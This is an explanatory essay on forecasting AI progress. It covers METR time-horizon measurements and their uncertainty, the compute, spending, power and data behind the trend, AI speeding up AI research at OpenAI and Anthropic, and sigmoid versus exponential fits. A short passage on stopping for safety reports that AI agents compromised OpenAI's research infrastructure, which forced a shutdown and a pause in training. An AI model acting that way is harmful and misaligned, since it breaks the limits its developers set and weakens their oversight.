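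Estimates of AI time horizons can be very uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long.

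| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 | 6.5 |

(The first three rows are from January 2026, before the correction to the curve fitting.)

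The interval for Mythos spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The measurement is therefore too imprecise to show whether the model was on trend or many months ahead or behind. Only five tasks were 16 hours or longer, so one more success raises a model's score on them by 20 percentage points. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

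METR typically calibrates a task with about four human attempts, so a task that takes a working week needs around 160 hours of a professional's time. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five. The results that interest forecasters most therefore rest largely on estimates of how long the work would take a person.

METR published a new version of its task suite on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press reports on it. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion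 times in the new suite are again estimates.

Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both give four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. The original figure was seven months, so the trend they describe as continuing is the faster, revised one. In March 2025, when the best horizon was about one hour, METR extended the seven-month trend in its announcement of the original paper (2025) and expected AI to complete many software tasks of days or weeks within five years. Doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to about six hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra, 18 months later, but the reported horizon is about 40 hours. The forecast was right that the horizon would grow but much too low on the rate, although the tasks changed between the two measurements.

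### Equal multiples and unequal steps

On a logarithmic chart, a rise from three minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether the two steps are equally hard for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school and university tests. It gives each task a hidden difficulty and each model a hidden ability, and the gap between them determines the chance of success. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could rise faster in some places than in others.

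The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes was barely harder for these models than one that takes two. A model therefore needs only a small gain in ability to move its horizon from three minutes to 30, and a much larger gain to move it from 30 minutes to five hours.

Nguyen and Fithian checked this by fitting the curve to some groups of tasks and predicting the results on others. Their estimates beat an improved version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so the finding affects the middle of METR's chart more than its latest points.

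Their most surprising result is that their direct estimates of ability, rescaled to fit the same axis, almost exactly matched METR's published time horizons. Their own corrected horizons matched less well. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have averaged over the flat stretch and produced a good measure of general ability on these tasks. The spacing of the models on the chart is then informative, but the labels in minutes are inaccurate in the middle of the range.

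Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The method does not use release dates to estimate horizons, so it does not force them to rise steadily over time. *How to game the METR plot* is more critical, arguing that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. That can't explain how horizons grew from minutes to hours, since the models did solve many longer tasks. The criticism applies better to the newest points, where few tasks are long enough to correct the curve if its shape is wrong.

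Among longer tasks, there could be new ranges where difficulty rises slowly or sharply with length. If month-long tasks were barely harder than week-long ones, horizons would jump from a week to a month with little gain in ability, whereas if they were much harder, horizons would barely grow even while ability kept growing as before. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the pattern found up to 30 hours should continue for longer tasks, but a forecaster who extends the trend to tasks of months or years assumes that it will.

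Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection in *General capability*. He argues that calling AI progress exponential or slowing requires a scale on which every step is an equal improvement, as every degree is an equal change in temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. The available measures can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The objection is convincing against claims that AI has become some number of times "more capable". It is weaker against a narrow forecast, such as the year in which a model will finish half of the month-long tasks in some defined set, because task length is measured in hours, which are equal units even if each extra hour doesn't require the same gain in ability.

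Component counts pass Lewis's test, since a doubling means twice as many components whether the starting count is a thousand or a billion. But this did not make each doubling equally valuable to computer buyers.

### Does a longer horizon mean a more useful AI?

Transistor counts stopped being a good guide to a computer's speed once clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s. Time horizons could similarly stop being a good guide to a model's usefulness if models improved faster at the kind of task METR tests than at the work people want done.

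Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon grew at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, but from a lower level. If it stays five times shorter, it will trail by 2.3 doublings, or about ten months at the rate measured since 2023. Someone who needs 80% reliability therefore has to wait longer for AI to handle tasks of a given length, but can expect the same pace of improvement. METR expects reliability levels above 80% to follow a similar trend, though it has not measured them.

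Results for other kinds of work are more mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 50% horizon also means little in domains where an AI's success depends only weakly on how long the task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this was true of METR's video-understanding tests, and that a study by Mertens and colleagues found the same weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

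Models can also be expected to do especially well on METR's older tasks, because these tasks can be scored automatically and reinforcement learning works well with automatic scoring. According to Newsroom America, this kind of training has driven progress in coding and mathematics, but developers struggle to use it when nobody can define success clearly or when results take a long time to appear, as in choosing a research direction. METR had already found that AI did worse on "messier" tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

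In its November update, METR tested this directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations that its own researchers might use and to score philosophical arguments. The models were worse than people at the scoring. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. That may be slightly too harsh, since according to Faisal, METR rated the work of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models are therefore improving at designing evaluations too, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast.

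Epoch ran a similar check on its own index, the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam gives the largest estimate of the gap. Naam used ECI scores to estimate recent models' horizons on METR's scale, and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal tasks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as on Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, so the estimates were roughly nine and six hours.

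A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half if both horizons double every 3.6 months. METR's trend would then still be a good guide to real work, after allowing for the delay. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the delay would keep growing, and METR's chart would resemble the transistor count after 2005.

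Naam's comparison is suggestive but not yet strong evidence of such a split. It covers the growth rate at one company over a few months, and one side of it is an estimate from a different index, not a measurement by METR. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses. As models improve, staff may also give them messier work. That would hold down the measured success rate even if the models got better at every kind of task, just as newcomers with slow modems held down average connection speeds.

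## Money, chips, power and research effort behind the AI trend

Moore foresaw the slowdown in the growth of component counts by splitting that growth into separate causes. Forecasters can likewise split the growth of AI's effective compute into better hardware, higher spending and algorithmic progress. Higher spending accounts for more than a third of the growth, and spending cannot keep rising at its recent rate for long. Hardware and algorithmic progress partly depend on rising spending, so a pause in that rise would probably slow AI by more than spending's direct share of the growth, unless AI takes over enough of the research to make up the difference.

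### The growth split into doublings

The growth factors that Genewein and colleagues multiply together are easier to compare as doublings per year, which add up.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 17% |
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 38% |
| Algorithmic progress | 3-fold | 1.58 | 45% |
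| All three together | 11.25-fold | 3.49 | 100% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs over the past decade. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold.

If spending stopped growing while the other two trends continued at 1.5-fold and 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from 3.4 months to 5.5. After ten years, effective compute would be about 3.4 million times its present level, compared with 32 billion times if all three trends continued.

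The latest figures suggest that spending is already growing more slowly than 2.5-fold. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, or 1.8 times the 2025 total, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). This comparison is rough because the totals include warehouses and ordinary data centres and leave out other companies, so spending on AI chips alone may have grown faster.

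The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate it at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. They calculated how much effective compute the growth in time horizons required, and attributed whatever training compute did not explain to algorithms. With training compute growing fourfold a year, their interval means effective compute could be growing anywhere from 8-fold to nearly 150-fold a year.

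Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, or 13-fold. These figures overstate how fast training methods improve, because prices also fall when companies run their models more efficiently or compete harder for customers.

The rate of hardware improvement has the longest record, but its sources are changing. If Google is right that the cost of a transistor has stopped falling, further gains in computing power per dollar must come from better chip design and from using fewer bits per number, and the second method is close to its limit.

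Multiplying the three factors describes the past correctly even if they affect one another, but it can mislead a forecaster who changes one and leaves the others alone. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so higher spending supports algorithmic progress as well as larger training runs. Chip sales pay for the development of better chips, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute.

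### The compute trend of 2018

One famous AI compute trend has already broken. OpenAI reported in *AI and compute* (May 2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. It had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go.

OpenAI noted that a doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. Its original wording, which AI Impacts copied, used a doubling period of 18 months and gave a 12-fold increase. OpenAI evidently first used the popular version of the law and later corrected the figures.

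Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that anyone could pay for such growth for long. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) called it "astoundingly fast". According to the March 2019 essay *On AI and Compute*, he pointed out that computing power per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in these projects. Most of the growth therefore came from companies spending more. The essay concluded that even companies as large as Google and Amazon could sustain this growth for only about another two and a half years, and perhaps less if they kept their research budgets steady.

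The essay assumed that compute grew tenfold a year and that its price halved every four years. It estimated that a project that stayed on the trend would cost about $700 million in late 2019, $50 billion in late 2021 and $3.5 trillion in late 2023. Google's whole research budget at the time was a little over $20 billion.

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, was more pessimistic. He argued that if the progress people had seen in AI since 2012 had taken a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each further increase would probably achieve less than they had assumed. The essay replied that nobody could observe AI's abilities precisely, so the new figures might instead mean that AI was more capable than it looked. Garfinkel's reasoning was sound if progress kept needing compute at the same rate, but better algorithms have since reduced that need.

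The trend in training compute broke almost immediately. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the compute of the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, although the trend implied about ten doublings. Rising cost does not explain this very well, because in 2018 the next few doublings were still cheap for a large technology company.

A more likely reason is that AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large project for its time. A trend line that ends on an unusually high point is too steep, and growth measured from that point looks too slow. Over the two periods combined, from 2012 to 2021, the increase was less than 600,000-fold. That is at most 4.4-fold a year, or a doubling about every 5.6 months, which is close to the fourfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues report for the past decade.

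Extending OpenAI's trend from 2018 to 2026 would have predicted about 300 million-fold growth in compute. Fourfold growth a year gives 65,000-fold, so the forecast would have been nearly 5,000 times too high. A forecast that compute would stay roughly level after the trend ended would also have been badly wrong. Carey was right that the pace was unaffordable, but companies now invest sums that few people in 2018 thought possible.

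### When better algorithms need more compute

Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends only on effective compute. The gain from better algorithms, A, in turn comes from experiments that use compute:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

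For A to keep growing at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so A^β must grow as fast as E^λ. This gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Algorithms can therefore improve at a constant percentage rate only while the compute for experiments also grows at a constant percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues found something similar for chips, where steady progress required more and more researchers.

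If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, everything in the model grows in step with that total:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizons. This last step also requires that doubling effective compute always multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the fact that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

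For OpenAI, λ/β is estimated at about 0.95, and 1% more training compute is estimated to raise the time horizon by about 0.45%. Together these estimates make c about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold each year, time horizons then grow 3.4-fold and double every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR originally measured.

Under the model, if spending were frozen and hardware alone raised research compute by 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress would slow from about 3-fold to about 1.5-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow by about 2.2-fold a year, rather than the 4.5-fold expected if algorithmic progress did not slow, and a seven-month doubling time for horizons would lengthen to nearly two years.

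#### The evidence and the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used the same methods and varied mainly the amount of compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope for both families. A shared slope explained 91% of the variation that compute could account for, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size.

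This evidence is modest support because it comes from two families and 30 data points, and most of the horizons were estimated from other tests. Many other models would predict the same straight line. The evidence also does not test the more important claim that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under this projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the simple trend implies.

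The delay is longer at 80% because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2030 on the old trend arrives in 2032, and one due in 2034 arrives in 2040. A milestone due before 2028 is not delayed.

The Llama and Qwen results level off slightly at the largest sizes. When Whitfill and colleagues included this leveling off in their model, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. They regard their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are falling.

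#### The assumption about AI researchers

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that algorithmic progress is limited by compute rather than by the number or speed of researchers. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more chips. They state that their forecast holds only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

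Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. Assuming that OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI raised total research labour tenfold a year, then by the same formula the extra labour would more than offset the loss from halving the growth of compute. The forecast of a seven-year delay therefore depends heavily on how much research AI can do.

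Since 2025, horizons have grown faster than the model can easily explain. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months, roughly half the original seven. If the doubling time for horizons is proportional to that for compute, research compute would have had to grow about 15-fold a year instead of fourfold, and there is no sign of that in the spending figures. Changes to METR's tasks may explain part of the difference, and new training methods and help from AI could explain the rest.

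### Would the calendar have been the better guide?

The history of chips offers an argument against forecasting from inputs such as compute and money. A forecaster in 1990 who extrapolated chip progress from the industry's annual revenue and investment would probably have done worse than one who extrapolated it over time. In one informal comparison, annual revenue and investment fitted the growth of Moore's law up to 2010 rather poorly. Cumulative investment fitted better, and time fitted slightly better still.

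The date alone has been a good predictor of chip progress, even though the passage of time does not itself improve chips, plausibly because opposing forces roughly cancelled out. Each generation was harder to develop than the last, but the industry was also richer and had better computers to help with the design. A forecast that included only some of these forces could be less accurate than one that ignored them all.

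Nearly everyone agrees that AI progress would slow if investment collapsed, so a moderate slowdown in investment should slow it at least somewhat. Moore's law provides little evidence about this, because investment in chips grew fairly steadily for decades and extrapolating from the date or from cumulative investment gave similar predictions. After 2010, cumulative investment would probably have been the better guide, although investors may have held back because Moore's law was already faltering.

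Progress in time horizons may also have different causes from progress in chips. Chipmakers learned partly by producing more chips, whereas an AI model's abilities depend directly on how much compute its developer puts into it. Extrapolating AI progress by date is reasonable while spending keeps rising as before. A forecasting model like that of Whitfill and colleagues becomes more useful once there is a specific reason to expect spending to slow.

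### Debt, electricity and data in late 2026

According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, mostly on data centres, equipment, energy and leases. The AI build-out had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer brought in enough cash to cover their investments.

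Companies in that position have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and thought this made trouble in one area more likely to spread.

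Carriers paid for the fibre boom the same way, by borrowing against expected demand. AI is better placed for now because its customers already use and pay for much of the capacity. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times that of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). But the company had also promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Those commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. AI is worse placed in another way, because its chips lose much of their value when the next generation arrives, whereas empty conduits from the fibre boom were still useful years later.

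Even well-funded data centres cannot always get electricity on time. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, as Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

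As a rough calculation, suppose AI used a fifth of data centres' electricity in 2025, or 97 terawatt-hours. If it also took three quarters of the increase in their electricity use by 2030, it would use about 483 terawatt-hours that year, which is growth of 38% a year. If chips also did 1.5 times as many calculations per unit of electricity each year, the world's AI computing could roughly double each year, whereas the hardware and spending trends imply 3.75-fold annual growth. The one-fifth share is only an assumption. A company could also enlarge its training runs faster than this for a while by using less of its computing for other things.

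The agency's projection already allows for delays in connecting data centres to the grid. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and companies will not build all of them. The agency also lists shortages of power equipment, memory and the chip packaging that NVIDIA's multi-die processors depend on. These constraints limit how fast the industry can build but not how much it can eventually build, so they are more likely to slow the trend than to end it.

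#### Running out of text

Language models learn first from existing text, and its supply does not grow with a company's budget. To use extra compute efficiently, a developer increases both the size of the model and the amount of text roughly with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fourfold every year, the developer therefore needs about twice as much text each year, or about a thousand times as much after ten years.

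Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage of text "relatively smoothly" by training models on data the models generate while solving problems in simulations or in the real world. Like other reinforcement learning, this works best where a computer can check the answer. Generating the data also takes compute, so this solution would make AI progress depend even more on chips and electricity.

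#### Stopping for safety

Developers may also slow down because they cannot control what they are building. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that on July 20, 2026, the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it added safeguards.

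In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A limit on one model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research, because researchers can use the same chips for other work.

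### AI doing AI research

Computers have helped design their successors for decades. Engineers laid out the earliest chips by hand, but nobody could place billions of transistors that way, so they now use software to arrange the components, route the wires and check the result. Faster computers run better design software, which helps engineers design faster computers. AI has recently begun to contribute to chip design too, and Genewein and colleagues cite an AI system that has improved circuits in production chips.

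Using better computers to design better chips did not make Moore's law accelerate, even though the industry also kept adding researchers. Without design software, the trend would probably have slowed much sooner. But design is only one step in making a better chip. Manufacturers also had to print finer lines and build cleaner factories, which software could not do for them.

AI research has fewer physical steps, since most of it consists of thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI agents can now do some of each. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay.

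OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) put the median at $2,400 a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely with the kind of work:

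- 79% for monitoring training runs
- 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users

These figures measure how much work researchers give to agents and how often it succeeds, but not how much faster AI improves. If agents speed up half of a researcher's work tenfold and do nothing for the other half, the whole job takes 55% as long, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. In its September report, OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. It adds that compute may become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

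Lines of code are an even weaker measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers now produces eight times as much code, but says this overstates the gain in productivity. When the company polled its staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output fourfold.

Some researchers doubt that agents can do the most important parts of AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) describes tests in which frontier agents still struggled to conduct a research project without a well-defined goal. The sample was small, and the researchers, who are known sceptics of explosive AI progress, call their findings tentative. Experts at a July 2025 workshop were divided, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some expected dramatic acceleration, and others saw AI as one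 more software tool for research. Design software was a tool of that kind for chip development.

#### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR was not paid for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

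Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

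Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also thinks much of that evidence is open to several interpretations. The finding that progress has sped up is fairly well supported, but the 80% figure is a judgment by people who saw more than anyone else outside the company, and readers have little other evidence for it.

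If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning:

1. Effective compute grows through training compute and algorithmic progress. If only algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
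2. Algorithmic progress needs both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. With compute unchanged, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so 4-fold to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. To sustain the new pace for several months, the boost to labour must keep growing, and by now it may be about tenfold.

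Anthropic employees informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold, which fits, but this is weak support because people judge their own productivity poorly and the company's poll gave a much lower figure.

The second step holds only if compute for experiments grows no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is unlikely, because when AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test them. In his formula, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone would take more than seven times as much labour, but tripling both labour and compute would be enough. Once he allows for the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

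Part of the disagreement is about how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, one could say that AI caused that part of the acceleration too. But a forecaster needs to know whether the acceleration would continue during a shortage of chips or electricity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic was able to add compute during the period METR observed. If Tadepalli is right, AI-driven research would still slow down when its compute stopped growing, though by less than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

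## Exponential, levelling off or accelerating

Forecasters variously read METR's chart of time horizons as showing growth that will continue at a steady exponential rate, level off like a sigmoid, or keep accelerating. Measurements since early 2026 have refuted one forecast of levelling off, but they are too imprecise to distinguish steady exponential growth from acceleration.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's points

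The best-known case for levelling off dates from February 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, when the curve stops getting steeper and the horizon is half its ceiling. The best fit put t₀ at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out. The sigmoid's root-mean-square error on the measured horizons was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

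The comparison favours the sigmoid because it measures errors in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of the time horizons. The newest model has a horizon of nearly three hours, so a 10% error on it counts ten times as much as a twofold error on GPT-4. The sigmoid therefore fits the last few models closely, and the earlier years of growth barely affect it. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, and present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

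A sigmoid past its inflection point should also be visible on a logarithmic chart. Its relative growth rate is r × (1 − horizon/ceiling), which falls to half its early value by the inflection point, so the doubling time has doubled by then. METR's doubling times had become shorter instead, even on its old task suite.

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but their inflection date implies one. OpenAI's o3, released shortly before that date, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released shortly after, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The horizon at the inflection is half the ceiling, so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes.

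| Model | Horizon | 95% interval | Compared with a 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old suite) | 289 minutes | 110–1,268 | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (new suite) | 320 minutes | 170–729 | 1.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 720 minutes | 318–3,960 | 3.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026 suite) | about 2,400 minutes | | 12 times |

METR published the first of these figures in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the fit did not include it. That result alone was weak evidence because its interval extends well below 200 minutes. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date, and that model's whole interval lies above the ceiling.

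### Was reasoning a one-time gain?

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for levelling off, which deserves more attention than the curve. They divide a model's ability into two parts. The base model learns from text, and reasoning is the skill of working through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released the first model trained specifically for reasoning, o1-preview, in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

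horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

If the base model and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid, reasoning can take off as the base model levels off, and the product of the two can look like one long exponential. In the fit, the inflection point falls in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

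They prove a general version of this for k technologies with equally steep sigmoids and evenly spaced inflection points. While all k are in their early phase, the product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. The growth rate then falls by about one each time a technology levels off, reaching zero after the last one. Growth can continue only if someone adds another technology.

This reasonably describes how many technologies improve. Chipmakers, for example, kept printing finer lines for decades by replacing each method as it neared its limit. But the theorem implies that growth weakens gradually as older technologies reach their limits, whereas horizons grew faster after reasoning arrived. The fitted version can match that faster growth only if reasoning improves more steeply than the base model did.

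The fitted version has also predicted poorly so far. METR's original trend implied a horizon of roughly five hours in mid-2026. If reasoning was then halfway to its ceiling and the base model could improve little further, the horizon could only about double, to ten hours. METR measured about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, four times that limit, though on different tasks.

A milder version of the argument is that reasoning gave a temporary boost, after which growth returns to the old seven-month doubling. The trend line would then be permanently higher, but there would be no ceiling. Doubling every 4.3 months for two years multiplies the horizon by 48, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by 11, so the boost would have left the horizon about four times longer than the old trend. The latest doubling time, about 3.6 months, shows no such return yet.

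### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Well before its inflection point, a sigmoid is almost exactly an exponential:

horizon ≈ ceiling × e^(−r·t₀) × e^(r·t)

The ceiling and the inflection date affect the early curve only through the coefficient in front of the exponential. If the ceiling is ten times higher and the inflection comes 3.3 doublings later, the coefficient and the early curve stay the same. With a seven-month doubling time, 3.3 doublings take just under two years.

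A sigmoid falls below its matching exponential by a fraction equal to the horizon divided by its ceiling, so a technology at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and one at 10% is 10% below. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster would have to measure horizons to within a few percent, but METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 2 to 8 hours.

One reason METR gives for not fitting a sigmoid is that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). For the same reason, a good exponential fit is no evidence that the ceiling is far away. The best clues to the ceiling usually come from outside the curve. In an epidemic, for example, the size of the population limits how many people can be infected.

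### Lindy's law

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the habit of answering every AI forecast by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he accepts that this is true but points out that it doesn't tell us when a trend will flatten. Forecasters have repeatedly expected trends to flatten at about the time they made their forecasts. His examples are United Nations projections of falling birth rates, official forecasts of solar power, and the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted.

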